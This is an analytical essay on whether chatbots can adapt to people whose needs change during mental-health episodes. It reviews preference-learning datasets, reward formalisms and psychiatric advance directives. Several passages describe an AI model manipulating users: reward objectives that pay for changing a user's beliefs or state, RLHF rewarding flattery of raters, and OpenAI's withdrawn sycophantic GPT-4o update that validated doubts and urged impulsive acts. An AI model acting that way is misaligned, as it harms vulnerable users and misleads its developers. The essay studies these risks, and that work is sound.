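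Because the personal terms $\delta_u$ are separate, the researchers could test them by setting them all to zero after fitting the model and measuring the accuracy lost on new comparisons. They used 200 users from Community Alignment, a large dataset from Meta, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The fitted model predicted choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model. Removing the personal terms changed its accuracy by 0.07 points, well within the noise. The terms did not help even for users with more than 250 comparisons, and weakening or removing the penalty that keeps $\delta_u$ small did not help either.

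Adapting the model to new users slightly reduced its accuracy. For 60 people the model had never seen, the population weights alone predicted 66.6% of choices. After the model learned personal terms from five comparisons per person, accuracy was 65.4%, and after 50 it was 66.1%. On PRISM, a person's own fitted preferences predicted their choices no better than another randomly chosen participant's preferences did.

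Eldagla and colleagues planted personal preferences to check that their method could detect them, since a faulty method could also find nothing. They first built 60 artificial users with known and often opposing tastes. A user's own fitted preferences predicted that user's choices about 40 points better than another user's did. In a second test, they took the real responses from PRISM and gave two groups of users opposite preferences. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, with only 15 comparisons per user. PRISM therefore holds enough data per person to reveal a strong, fixed difference between people. The researchers acknowledge that the tests do not rule out weaker preferences or ones that take a different form.

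They also found a serious fault in the evidence for LoRe's reported ten-point gain on PRISM. The released code formatted each winning response as plain text and each losing one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the winner by its punctuation. When they fixed this and a smaller error, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. The LoRe researchers indicated in private correspondence that the fault had affected their published figures. The reported gain is therefore not reliable evidence for personalisation.

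Another check suggests that people in these datasets have a lot in common. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted population weights to each. The weights from one half correctly predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for that half's own weights. But about a third of the choices remain unexplained. Random error, personal taste and passing states could all contribute, and the data cannot separate them.

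### Could people have shown different preferences?

The participants may also have been choosing between answers that were too similar. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about answers to everyday prompts. Within each country, people differed widely in the values they wanted an answer to reflect, while the 21 language models tested were much more alike. The models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, often none of them reflected traditional values.

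If the answers on offer are all similar, a person's choice reveals little about what they want. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with PRISM's prompts. They had a language model pick whichever answer better fitted a given value, then trained other models on its choices. With PRISM's original answers, training hardly moved the models towards that value. They then had one model write four answers together, instructing it to make them represent diverse values. Models fine-tuned on choices between these answers beat their starting versions in roughly 70% to 90% of cases.

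This could partly explain the lack of personal preferences in PRISM, and it applies equally to rare needs. If all the available answers are brisk, someone in an episode cannot choose a paced one. A shared model would then never learn to connect the cue with B, however capable it was.

The explanation works less well for Community Alignment, because Zhang and colleagues built that dataset to avoid the problem. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, who chose among deliberately varied answers. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The personal terms still added nothing on this dataset. However, the instructions asked for answers that varied in values, and such answers may not vary in pace or in how much they contain. The dataset also repeats prompts across different people, while a study of episodes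 would need to repeat them with the same person at different times.

### What the averages could hide

Neither study sampled people both in and out of episodes. Kirk and colleagues' experiment took 52 minutes on average, too short to show how a person's needs change over weeks. The conversations about emotional wellbeing are the most relevant evidence, and the trained models kept their advantage there even though PRISM had not covered the subject. But participants could talk about good experiences as well as stress, and the study did not compare people in crisis with people who were well. People in a severe episode may also be unlikely to sign up for an hour-long chatbot study.

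A bigger problem is that the personal terms in both studies are fixed for each user. If everyone has episodes equally often and needs the same change during them, the best value of $\delta_u$ is zero for everybody. Removing the personal terms would then not hurt performance, as Eldagla and colleagues found, even if the shared model failed every user in every episode. For the same reason, a personalised model would do no better than a pooled one. Both results are evidence against large, stable differences between people in these datasets, but they are almost no evidence about changes within a person.

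An average can also hide a few people with large losses. If one participant in 20 rated the personalised model 29 points above the pooled one, and everyone else rated them equally, the average gap would be about 1.46 points, the same as in PRISM-X. The average does not distinguish this from a slight improvement for everyone, although the two situations are very different for a developer.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, recommend reporting accuracy for each user as well as the average. They compared several personalisation methods on three datasets and found that the choice of dataset mattered a lot. Among five annotators of Reddit summaries, the majority's choice matched each person's own 81% to 87% of the time, which left little for personalisation to improve. Among eight simulated users in another dataset, the figure ranged from 33% to 93%, so the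 majority's choices predicted some users' choices less accurately than chance. Personalisation also lowered scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%, a loss that a shared model avoids.

Reporting results for each user would still not reveal episodes in which that user's needs change. Dong and colleagues argue that the consistency of each person's preferences limits the possible gain from personalisation. But choices that change during an episode also look inconsistent, so this limit would underestimate what a better model could achieve for the people whose needs vary most.

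## The view that a steady standard protects people whose judgement varies

The views so far differ on whose preferences a model should learn, but on all of them a person's choices are evidence of what is good for that person. Some mental states make that evidence less reliable. Someone in a manic episode may want encouragement to put their savings into a business they thought of last night. Someone in despair may prefer a chatbot that agrees nothing will ever improve. Even a model that recognised these states perfectly would encourage the spending and confirm the despair if it gave the answers that people in the same state had rated highest. On the fifth view, a model should instead keep to a steady standard of what is good for the person, whatever their mood.

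Under a steady standard, the chatbot can still vary its replies. The person with the official letters wants to deal with them whatever state they are in. An episode changes only how much they can take in at once, so the chatbot can slow down for them. The standard matters when an episode changes what the person is trying to do.

### When the person's own scoring changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal language for this problem. The usual model of an AI system's decisions, a Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. Theirs, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has a family of them:

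$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of outside situations and $A$ is the set of actions open to the AI. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a state of the person, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their judgement, and $R_\theta$ scores the AI's actions as the person would in that state. The transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of each next situation and state of the person. Because this probability depends on $a_t$, the AI's actions can change the person's state and therefore how they would score the AI.

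If one policy is best according to every $\theta$ the person could reach, there is no dispute. Otherwise the developer has to choose which $\theta$ to judge by, and detecting the person's state more accurately doesn't settle that choice. Carroll and colleagues address the suggestion that a single reward function could take $\theta$ as an input. They reply that this either leaves the choice open or amounts to scoring each moment by the person's judgement at that moment.

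They call that option real-time reward, and they illustrate its danger with the example of a man named Bob. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he scores each later exposure at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three exposures add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises the total converts him.

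The same incentive arises beyond Bob's case. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple cases with one irreversible change, real-time reward favours changing the person if the period is long enough and the changed person can be made happier on average than the unchanged one. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably help, because clickbait raises a user's score today but later makes them trust the system less.

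### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

In an invented example, a person is manic at the start of a three-week period. Each week, a chatbot can encourage their bold plans, urge caution, or do neither.

| Value of one week | Cheer on | Urge caution | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged during the episode | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Judged when well | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose cheering keeps the episode going for another week, caution ends it, and staying out gives it a 50% chance of ending. Once it ends, it doesn't return during the three weeks. The table applies the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

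| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's in each week | Cheers on throughout |
| Myopic reward | The person's in the current week, ignoring later weeks | Cheers on throughout |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to all three weeks | Cheers on throughout |
| Initial reward | The person's when the developer learned their preferences | Cheers on if that was during the episode, urges caution if it was before |
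| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have been each week without the AI | Cheers on for two weeks, then urges caution |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's in each week, but the AI may not alter the course of their states | Stays out until the episode ends, then urges caution |
| Privileged reward | That of one state the developer treats as authoritative, here being well | Urges caution throughout |
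| ParetoUD | Every state's, and none may do worse than with no AI | Stays out throughout |

Under real-time reward, cheering scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, while caution scores −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. Cheering scores higher because it both pleases the person now and keeps them in the state that gives high scores. Final reward has the same flaw, since the chatbot can influence the person's state when they give the verdict. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF is close to final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it. A model can therefore score higher by persuading raters, for example by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

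The steady standard corresponds to privileged reward, which works here only because the example assumes that the person's judgement when well is the right one. Choosing which judgement to use is a moral decision that mathematics can't settle. Even a fixed standard can lead to a bad outcome for the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though the reward by his new judgement would be −10 per step.

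A standard fixed at the time of learning can also lock in a bad state. If a therapy chatbot learns what a user wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be much use. Their examples prove these failures are possible but don't show how common they are. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of whose wishes count.

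### Choosing for changing selves

Philosophers have studied the same question outside AI. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, distinguishes temptation from lasting changes in preference. At one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want thirty and regret it afterwards. Most people favour the one o'clock preference. They are less sure which preference to favour when someone doesn't want children but would value being a parent above almost everything else after adopting a child. The new preference lasts, and there seems no reason to dismiss it as a lapse.

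Mania that ends in regret resembles temptation, which supports the case for a steady standard. But a serious diagnosis or a bereavement can change someone's values permanently, and at first the change can look like an episode. A model that always waited for a person's earlier values to return would sometimes treat a lasting change as a temporary one.

One of the solutions Pettigrew discusses treats a person as a group of selves at different times, who must decide together. In a draft of his book, Pettigrew (2018), *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he recommends a weighted average. In simplified notation, the value of option $a$ is

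$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s\,\|\,a)\sum_i \alpha_i\,U_i(a,s)$$

where $P(s\,\|\,a)$ is how likely the person now thinks outcome $s$ would be if they chose $a$, $U_i$ is the utility assigned by the self at time $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight. The weight depends on how closely the self is connected to the one making the decision, through shared memories and beliefs, shared values, and sacrifices that one made for the other's benefit.

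For a single week in the mania example, caution beats cheering if the well selves have more than two thirds of the total weight. If weight followed time and the person were manic for 10% of their life, the well selves would have 90% of the weight and caution would win. But this result depends on putting both selves' scores on the same scale. If mania made every feeling ten times as intense, so that the episode scores were +20 and −20, cheering would win because caution would need the well selves to have more than 95% of the weight.

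Pettigrew's weights raise a further difficulty because they depend on closeness to the self who is deciding, which during an episode is the self in the episode. If the person then feels little connection to their usual values, the rule could give those values little weight just when the steady standard most depends on them.

Asking the person afterwards is an attractive alternative, but it works badly if the influence on them lasts. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people nudged approve of it. In Pettigrew's counterexample, a government uses emotional blackmail and subliminal messages to make a reluctant person adopt a child. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the adoption, but the government still violated their autonomy. The test may work better after mania, if the person has returned to their earlier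 values.

### The update that users liked

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in 2025 shows how approval in the moment can mislead a developer. OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledges that this behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional reliance.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call". It also said that it had not previously made personal advice a main focus of its safety work, although people were using ChatGPT for it much more than they had a year earlier.

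OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the update went out, so a written standard was not enough. The standard also has to affect training and release decisions. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon regret. But long-term satisfaction is close to final reward, and Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that earns it in the wrong way. A user, Alice, asks for help eating healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, and in the end she is truly content with eating badly.

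OpenAI's account is good evidence that user approval can make a model depart from a standard its developer had endorsed. Kirk and colleagues' PRISM-X experiment supports this, since training on people's ratings made models more sycophantic. That this harms people in mania or despair is still an inference.

### What people choose for themselves in advance

In psychiatry, people can use a directive to decide which of their own judgements should prevail. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well writes down what treatment they want in a future crisis. In a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, they consent in advance to treatment they expect to refuse during the crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German interview study, explains that they cannot revoke the directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

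Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed 932 people with bipolar disorder through the charity Bipolar UK. They asked whether a care plan should stand even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode. Most (77%) thought this was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against. Among the supporters who explained their answer, 89% said their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell.

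Of the opponents who gave reasons, 40% rejected that premise, saying their thinking during an episode was still valid. One described mania as a happy and productive time that moved life forward, and feared that a psychiatrist would never accept this. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". The survey can't give a reliable figure for everyone with bipolar disorder, because fewer than 6% of people on the mailing list completed it and the question opened with the claim that some people think such statements are a good idea.

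Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons*, cite a survey of 1,011 users of mental health services in five US cities. Between 66% and 77% said they would want a psychiatric advance directive if they had help writing it, but only 4% to 13% had one. The paper also gives evidence against the fear that people would use directives to refuse all psychiatric treatment. None of the 402 directives that researchers had analysed in the United States, Britain and India did so.

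The best evidence on results comes from a French trial reported in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022). The trial recruited 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had been in hospital involuntarily within the past year. Half, chosen at random, could write a directive with help from a peer worker, a trained supporter who has also experienced mental illness. Over the next 12 months, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the others. The share admitted to hospital for any reason differed much less (35.7% against 39.9%), and that difference could be due to chance.

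The reason the offer worked is less clear. Of the 196 people who received it, 107 wrote a directive, 29 used theirs in a crisis, and staff complied with 22 of those. Talking through past crises with a peer worker may have helped by itself. Everyone also knew which group they were in, which could have affected decisions about admission. Still, Tinland and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of five earlier trials, in which advance statements cut the risk of compulsory admission by 25%.

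### When others override a directive

A directive helps only if staff find and follow it. Scholten and colleagues cite a US study of 90 crises in which the treatment team had consulted the directive. On average, care matched 67% of the directive's instructions, about the same as for directives on physical illness.

The law often permits staff to override a psychiatric directive. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) compares three countries. In Switzerland, clinicians can override a directive when the patient is in hospital involuntarily. In the Netherlands, they can do so when the patient meets the legal criteria for compulsory treatment, which include a risk of serious harm. In Germany, a valid refusal of treatment is binding even during involuntary commitment. All three countries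 treat refusals of non-psychiatric care as binding, even when they could shorten the patient's life.

Clinicians also disagree with each other. *Management of patients with an advance decision and suicidal behaviour*, a systematic review, describes cases in which emergency clinicians wanted to follow a written refusal of treatment, while psychiatrists saw the suicide attempt as a result of distress and wanted to treat the patient.

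Directives support part of the case for a steady standard, because many people who know their own episodes well want an earlier judgement to take priority over a later one. But a directive has authority because the person wrote it, whereas a company's standard comes from strangers.

### The objection from paternalism

The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, a UN body, holds that others must respect a disabled person's decisions at all times, including in a crisis. It regards overruling people on the basis of their mental capacity as discriminatory. Scholten and colleagues reply that this approach would make directives useless when people most want them. Someone in a mental health crisis can usually still say no clearly, and that refusal would then cancel the directive.

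They would instead assess whether the person can make the particular decision at hand. The person must understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason about it and express a choice. The assessment takes a professional 20 to 30 minutes. A diagnosis doesn't determine the result, since many people with mental disorders can make such decisions. A substantial share of people without a mental disorder are unable to.

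A chatbot has no such assessment to rely on. It would probably judge by signs in the text, and could treat grief, ordinary sadness or a passing mention of a disability as evidence that someone can't think clearly. A recently bereaved person who asks for help selling a house might get a lecture on avoiding big decisions. Timing is difficult even in psychiatry. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that such contracts usually take effect when the patient is most likely still legally competent.

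A uniform standard also depends on its writer's idea of a typical user and of how much encouragement or caution that user should get. OpenAI conceded in its first statement that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". Someone who has calmly planned a risky change of career may get the same warnings as someone who thought of it during a sleepless night.

This objection is much stronger against a chatbot that decides who is fit to judge for themselves than against a standard that limits the chatbot's own conduct. A chatbot can refuse to flatter people or push them towards impulsive acts without diagnosing anyone, and users who are well lose nothing. It can point out the risks of a business plan to anyone and still help them write it.

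### Letting people set the standard in advance

As a middle course, users could decide, while well, what should change during an episode. Someone can already tell a chatbot to give one step at a time on a bad day. A self-binding instruction would also apply when the person objects. They might write, "If I'm sleeping three hours a night and want to resign, don't draft the letter until I've waited two days."

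Under Dutch law, Gloeckler and colleagues explain, a self-binding directive must state the signs that activate it, the care the person wants, how long compulsory treatment may last, when the document expires and whom to contact. Someone must assess the person's capacity when the person writes the directive. Before staff can act on it, a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise treatment. A chatbot company could easily copy the form, but it would have no equivalent of the psychiatrist or the judge.

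Consent can go out of date. Respondents in Gergel and colleagues' survey worried that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document, or that they couldn't foresee the situation in which it would apply. A few feared pressure from relatives or clinicians. An expiry date would help with forgotten instructions, and regular reminders could prompt people to record changes of mind, but neither would show that a controlling partner had dictated the text.

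Making the directive useful would reduce the person's privacy, because it would list their warning signs and the chatbot would have to check every conversation for them. In the French trial, participants chose whether a health worker or their psychiatrist kept the directive, and in a crisis somebody had to tell staff that it existed. This gave participants some control over a sensitive record, but made it easier for staff to miss. A chatbot that stored the directive could always consult it, but anyone who gained access to the account could read it too.

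The hardest problem is whether to let users cancel the instruction. If they can cancel it at any moment, it will fail in the episode it was written for, but if they can't, a mistaken activation will leave someone who is well unable to turn it off. With the invented cue from the letters example, 43% of the messages that set off the instruction would come from ordinary days. That is tolerable if the chatbot only gives a slower explanation, which leaves the person 0.05 worse off, but not if it refuses to help with an urgent decision.

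German and Dutch law suggest making an instruction harder to revoke when a mistaken revocation would do more harm. People mainly use German directives to refuse treatment, and can revoke them without formalities because a mistaken revocation leads to care. Dutch self-binding directives authorise treatment against the person's will, and revoking one requires the same steps as making it. Chatbot users could similarly cancel instructions about pace or tone at once, while an instruction to delay a resignation letter might lapse only after the two days the user had chosen. The user could still write the letter themselves or open a different chatbot, which limits both the protection and the danger of the delay.

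## How much one person varies, and whether models notice

An instruction for bad days is useful only if bad days differ enough from ordinary ones and the chatbot notices them. Several groups published measurements relevant to both conditions in 2026. One finding, that about three quarters of the psychological variation in people's writing comes from changes within each person, is weak evidence because random numbers would produce almost the same figure. The evidence that models fail to adjust to changes is stronger, though it comes mainly from simulated users.

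### The Chameleon dataset

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) introduced Chameleon, a dataset of 5,001 posts by 1,667 users of the discussion site Reddit, with three posts from each user, each in a different subreddit (a Reddit community for a particular topic). The researchers scored every post on 26 dimensions: five personality traits, ten values, five measures of motivation and attitudes to six kinds of risk.

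The posts were scored in two ways. One program matched words against dictionaries of emotional and social language, and the other used GPT-4o to pick out and interpret revealing passages. In both cases, GPT-4o then filled in standard psychological questionnaires as if it were the post's author. The users never filled in a questionnaire themselves, and no human rater checked the scores.

The analysis splits the score of user $u$ in subreddit $c$ into three parts:

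$$\psi_{u,c} = \tau_u + \sigma_{u,c} + \epsilon_{u,c}$$

Here $\tau_u$ is the user's trait, $\sigma_{u,c}$ is their state in that context and $\epsilon_{u,c}$ is measurement error. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of all variation that comes from traits:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{Var}(\tau)}{\text{Var}(\tau)+\text{Var}(\sigma)+\text{Var}(\epsilon)}$$

An ICC of 1 would mean that each user gets the same score in every subreddit, and an ICC of 0 that one user's posts resemble each other no more than strangers' posts do. Harry and colleagues reported an average ICC of 0.26 with the dictionary method and 0.28 with the GPT-4o method. They concluded that 72–74% of the variation is within persons, and called this part "state".

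### Random scores would give almost the same figure

The 72–74% is what remains after subtracting the trait share, so it includes measurement error as well as state. Chameleon has only one post per user in each subreddit, so the two cannot be separated.

The small number of posts causes a second problem. Suppose every score were a random number with a variance of 1, so that neither traits nor states existed. The average of a user's three scores would still differ from one user to the next, with a variance of one third. Someone who mistook this for trait variance would calculate an ICC of

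$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+1} = 0.25$$

and report that 75% of the variation was within persons. More generally, if the true trait share is $\rho$, this calculation gives $(1+2\rho)/(4-\rho)$.

Harry and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error in users' averages inflates their trait share, which suggests that they used this calculation. If so, the reported 0.26 and 0.28 correspond to true trait shares of about 2% and 5%. They infer from the inflation that state may matter even more than they reported. But a smaller trait share also means that more of the variance could be error.

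*Personas Are Not People* (2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, supports the correction. Harry and Feng corrected the ICC for the five personality traits in Chameleon and got an average of 0.013. They say the earlier 72–74% figure included measurement noise, and they describe the dataset's real within-person signal as "faint". They still attribute the other 99% to people varying across situations, although the correction removes noise only from the trait share, so the 99% still includes it.

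A trait share of 1% is hard to believe as a fact about people, since it would mean that someone's scores on two posts barely help you predict their score on the third. Harry and colleagues cite the psychologist William Fleeson, who typically found ICCs of 0.20 to 0.40 for personality as people express it from moment to moment. More likely, the Chameleon scores are mostly error. When the two methods scored the same posts on the same dimension, their scores correlated at only 0.06 on average. If both methods are equally good, only about 11% of the variation in their combined score comes from anything they both detect.

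The two methods agreed much better on whole profiles, with an average correlation of 0.71 across the 26 dimensions of a post. But the correlation could be high just because nearly everyone scores higher on benevolence than on gambling. In that case, one person's profile would match a stranger's almost as well as their own.

Harry and colleagues argue that noise would have made the ICCs vary more across dimensions and between methods. With 1,667 users, however, pure noise would put nearly all the ICCs within about 0.02 of 0.25. Harry and colleagues also sorted the posts into six psychological types and found that 94.7% of users had posts in at least two. Assigning posts at random to six equally likely types would give 97%.

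Chameleon's best evidence for real changes is that posts differed between communities in the expected directions. By both methods, posts in a forum about suicidal thoughts scored higher on neuroticism and lower on competence than posts in a general forum, while posts about personal finance scored higher on security and achievement. People do write differently in different settings, but we can't tell from Chameleon how much of the difference between one person's posts comes from this. It also didn't measure what kind of answer each person needed.

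### What models did with a psychological profile

Harry and colleagues next tested whether language models respond to a user's state. They took six profiles from the dataset, including a "distressed" one with high anxiety and low confidence and a "driven" one with ambition and a taste for action. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B answered 127 questions under each profile and again without one. The researchers measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

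The average similarity ranged from 0.77 for Llama to 0.85 for Qwen. Adding any of the six profiles changed the answers by about the same amount, between 19% and 22%. The researchers concluded that the models were "state-blind" and gave distressed and driven users essentially the same response.

The experiment doesn't support this conclusion, because each model was told to *be* the person in the profile. When asked whether military strength is the best way to ensure peace, Llama played the distressed person by expressing worry and wondering whether it was overthinking. This was a fair impersonation of an anxious person, but it would be a terrible way to respond to someone who is anxious. Two profiles can also change answers by the same amount in different directions. All three models came out in 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the models people use at the end of 2026.

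A second test covered reward models. GPT-4o wrote one answer to each question without seeing a profile. Three small open reward models then scored that answer with each profile attached to the question. The table gives the change from the score without a profile, in standard deviations.

| Reward model | Distressed profile | Driven profile | Range over all six profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 | +0.31 to +0.77 |
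| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 | −1.16 to −0.89 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 | −1.12 to −1.02 |

For the distressed profile, ArmoRM's score rose by 0.76 while Skywork's fell by 1.12. Harry and colleagues infer that training on ArmoRM would produce a model that prioritises vulnerable users, while training on Skywork would produce one that neglects them.

Judging by the last column, Skywork was probably just reacting to the presence of psychological text in the prompt, whatever the text described. Its scores fell by about the same amount for every profile, and by only 0.10 more for the distressed profile than for the driven one. ArmoRM distinguished between those two profiles, but it raised scores just as much for a confident, self-directed profile as for the distressed one.

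Such shifts may not affect training, since only the gaps between scores for the same prompt matter. If Skywork scored every answer to a distressed user one point lower, the best answer would still score highest. This study scored only one answer under each profile, so it can't show whether training with a reward model would lead to worse treatment of distressed users. To test that, researchers would need to score at least two answers under each profile and see whether the order changes in the right direction.

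### Should a score depend on the user's state?

Behind the reward-model test lies a principle that Harry and colleagues call state-invariance. For a question $q$, a response $r$ and any two user profiles $a_i$ and $a_j$, they require

$$RM(r \mid q, a_i) = RM(r \mid q, a_j)$$

Their analogy is a teacher who adapts to anxious students. Whoever assesses the teaching shouldn't mark it down because the students were struggling.

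This is a reasonable rule against prejudice, but applied to reward models it would prevent the adaptation they want. For the person with the official letters, the brisk response A is worth 0.05 more than the paced response B on ordinary days and 0.8 less in an episode. A reward model that followed the principle would have to give each response the same score in both states. It would therefore always rank them the same way, and a language model trained on those scores could not learn to switch between them.

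The principle also fits poorly with the researchers' own questions. They wrote 50 of the 127 so that the right response would depend on the user's psychology, but then counted it as a violation when scores for those questions changed with the profile.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) defines reward the opposite way, as $R(x, r; u_t)$, where $x$ is the conversation so far, $r$ is the response, and $u_t$ is the user's preferences at time $t$. A model isn't given $u_t$ and has to infer it from what the user has said. Under this definition, a score that ignores a change in the user's needs is a mistake. This is the better definition for people with episodes. It still allows a ban on prejudice, since a reward model shouldn't score an answer lower for a distressed person if it serves them as well as it serves anyone else.

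### How often life events change preferences

HorizonBench tests whether models keep up with a user whose preferences change. To make its simulated users realistic, Li and colleagues first surveyed 160 people about every two weeks for 13 weeks. In each survey, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as spicy food or taking risks, on a seven-point scale. They also named something new they expected to do within two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they reported whether it had happened and rated those six preferences again.

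The researchers had complete ratings from before and after 470 events that had happened or were under way. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By that measure, 17.5% of the events changed preferences (95% confidence interval: 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average.

The result depends heavily on the three-point threshold. The middle column below comes from the study. The last column is calculated by assuming that nobody's preferences changed, that each rating had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.15 points, and that no rating was near the end of the scale.

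| Smallest move that counts | Events that meet the criterion | Random error alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 80% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 70% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 18% |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2% |

Random error of a plausible size can therefore explain the headline figure by itself, but not the rest of the column. The real data contain fewer moderate moves and more very large ones than uniform error would produce, so the large moves are concentrated in particular events or people. They could be real changes of preference or the result of careless rating by a few participants.

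Participants in the study also reported which events they had cancelled or delayed, and the researchers left these out of the calculation. If ratings moved almost as much after a cancelled holiday as after a real one, most of the movement would be unrelated to the holiday. The data are public, so anyone could make this comparison.

Even if the 17.5% is real, it doesn't measure how often people's needs change in an illness or a crisis. Participants had chosen and planned their new experiences, while illnesses and crises are usually unplanned. All but one of the 160 participants were under 40. The surveys covered preferences about food, work and daily life, and didn't include ratings of chatbot answers.

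### Models often miss a change that nobody spells out

Each of HorizonBench's 360 simulated users has a six-month history of chatbot conversations, averaging about 4,300 turns. Language models wrote each history from a hidden record of that user's preferences. Sometimes a life event changes several preferences at once. The user mentions the event but not the new preferences, although later conversations may express them.

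One simulated user runs a restaurant. After a breakup she asks for gentle stories and imagery, and the chatbot provides them. Over the next two months a fire damages the restaurant, she wins a heritage award, and the kind of emotional support she prefers changes from stories to step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate she asks for "a confidence jolt", and the model must choose from five replies. The correct one is a three-step plan, but the options also include a scene-setting story that fits her old preference.

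Li and colleagues tested 25 models on 4,245 such questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. These scores don't show how models treat typical users, because the researchers kept a question only if five models got it wrong without seeing the history. This removed about 90% of the candidates, including any question where a model's default answer suited the user. In the remaining questions, the user wants something a model wouldn't guess, which makes the benchmark hard but also relevant to people with unusual needs.

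All 25 models were less accurate when a preference had changed, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average (25.1% against 27.9%), so change did not cause most of their errors. When they answered wrongly about a changed preference, they picked the outdated option 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. That figure was 38.2% on questions written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% and 24.6% on questions written by the other two models, so something about o3's questions may explain most of the excess. Accuracy fell by about the same amount after a change, whichever model wrote the questions.

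A smaller experiment isolates the problem better. The researchers took 200 questions about changed preferences and gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference.

| Accuracy | Full history | Relevant conversations only | Change stated in one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
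| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 27.0% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 63.5% | 58.0% | 69.0% |

Removing irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the history's length wasn't why the models failed. Telling the models what had changed raised accuracy by 22 points for one and 11 for the other. A paraphrase that avoided naming the new preference worked nearly as well, which suggests that the models weren't just matching words. But GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong even after effectively being told the answer, so failing to notice changes explains only some of its errors.

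People can often infer the new preference. Three annotators read the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event, then chose the new preference from a list of five. The majority picked the intended one for 52 of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models', since they didn't have to find the event or match a preference to a full reply. On the 42 questions where all three annotators were right, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76% with the full history and GPT-6 Astra scored 33%.

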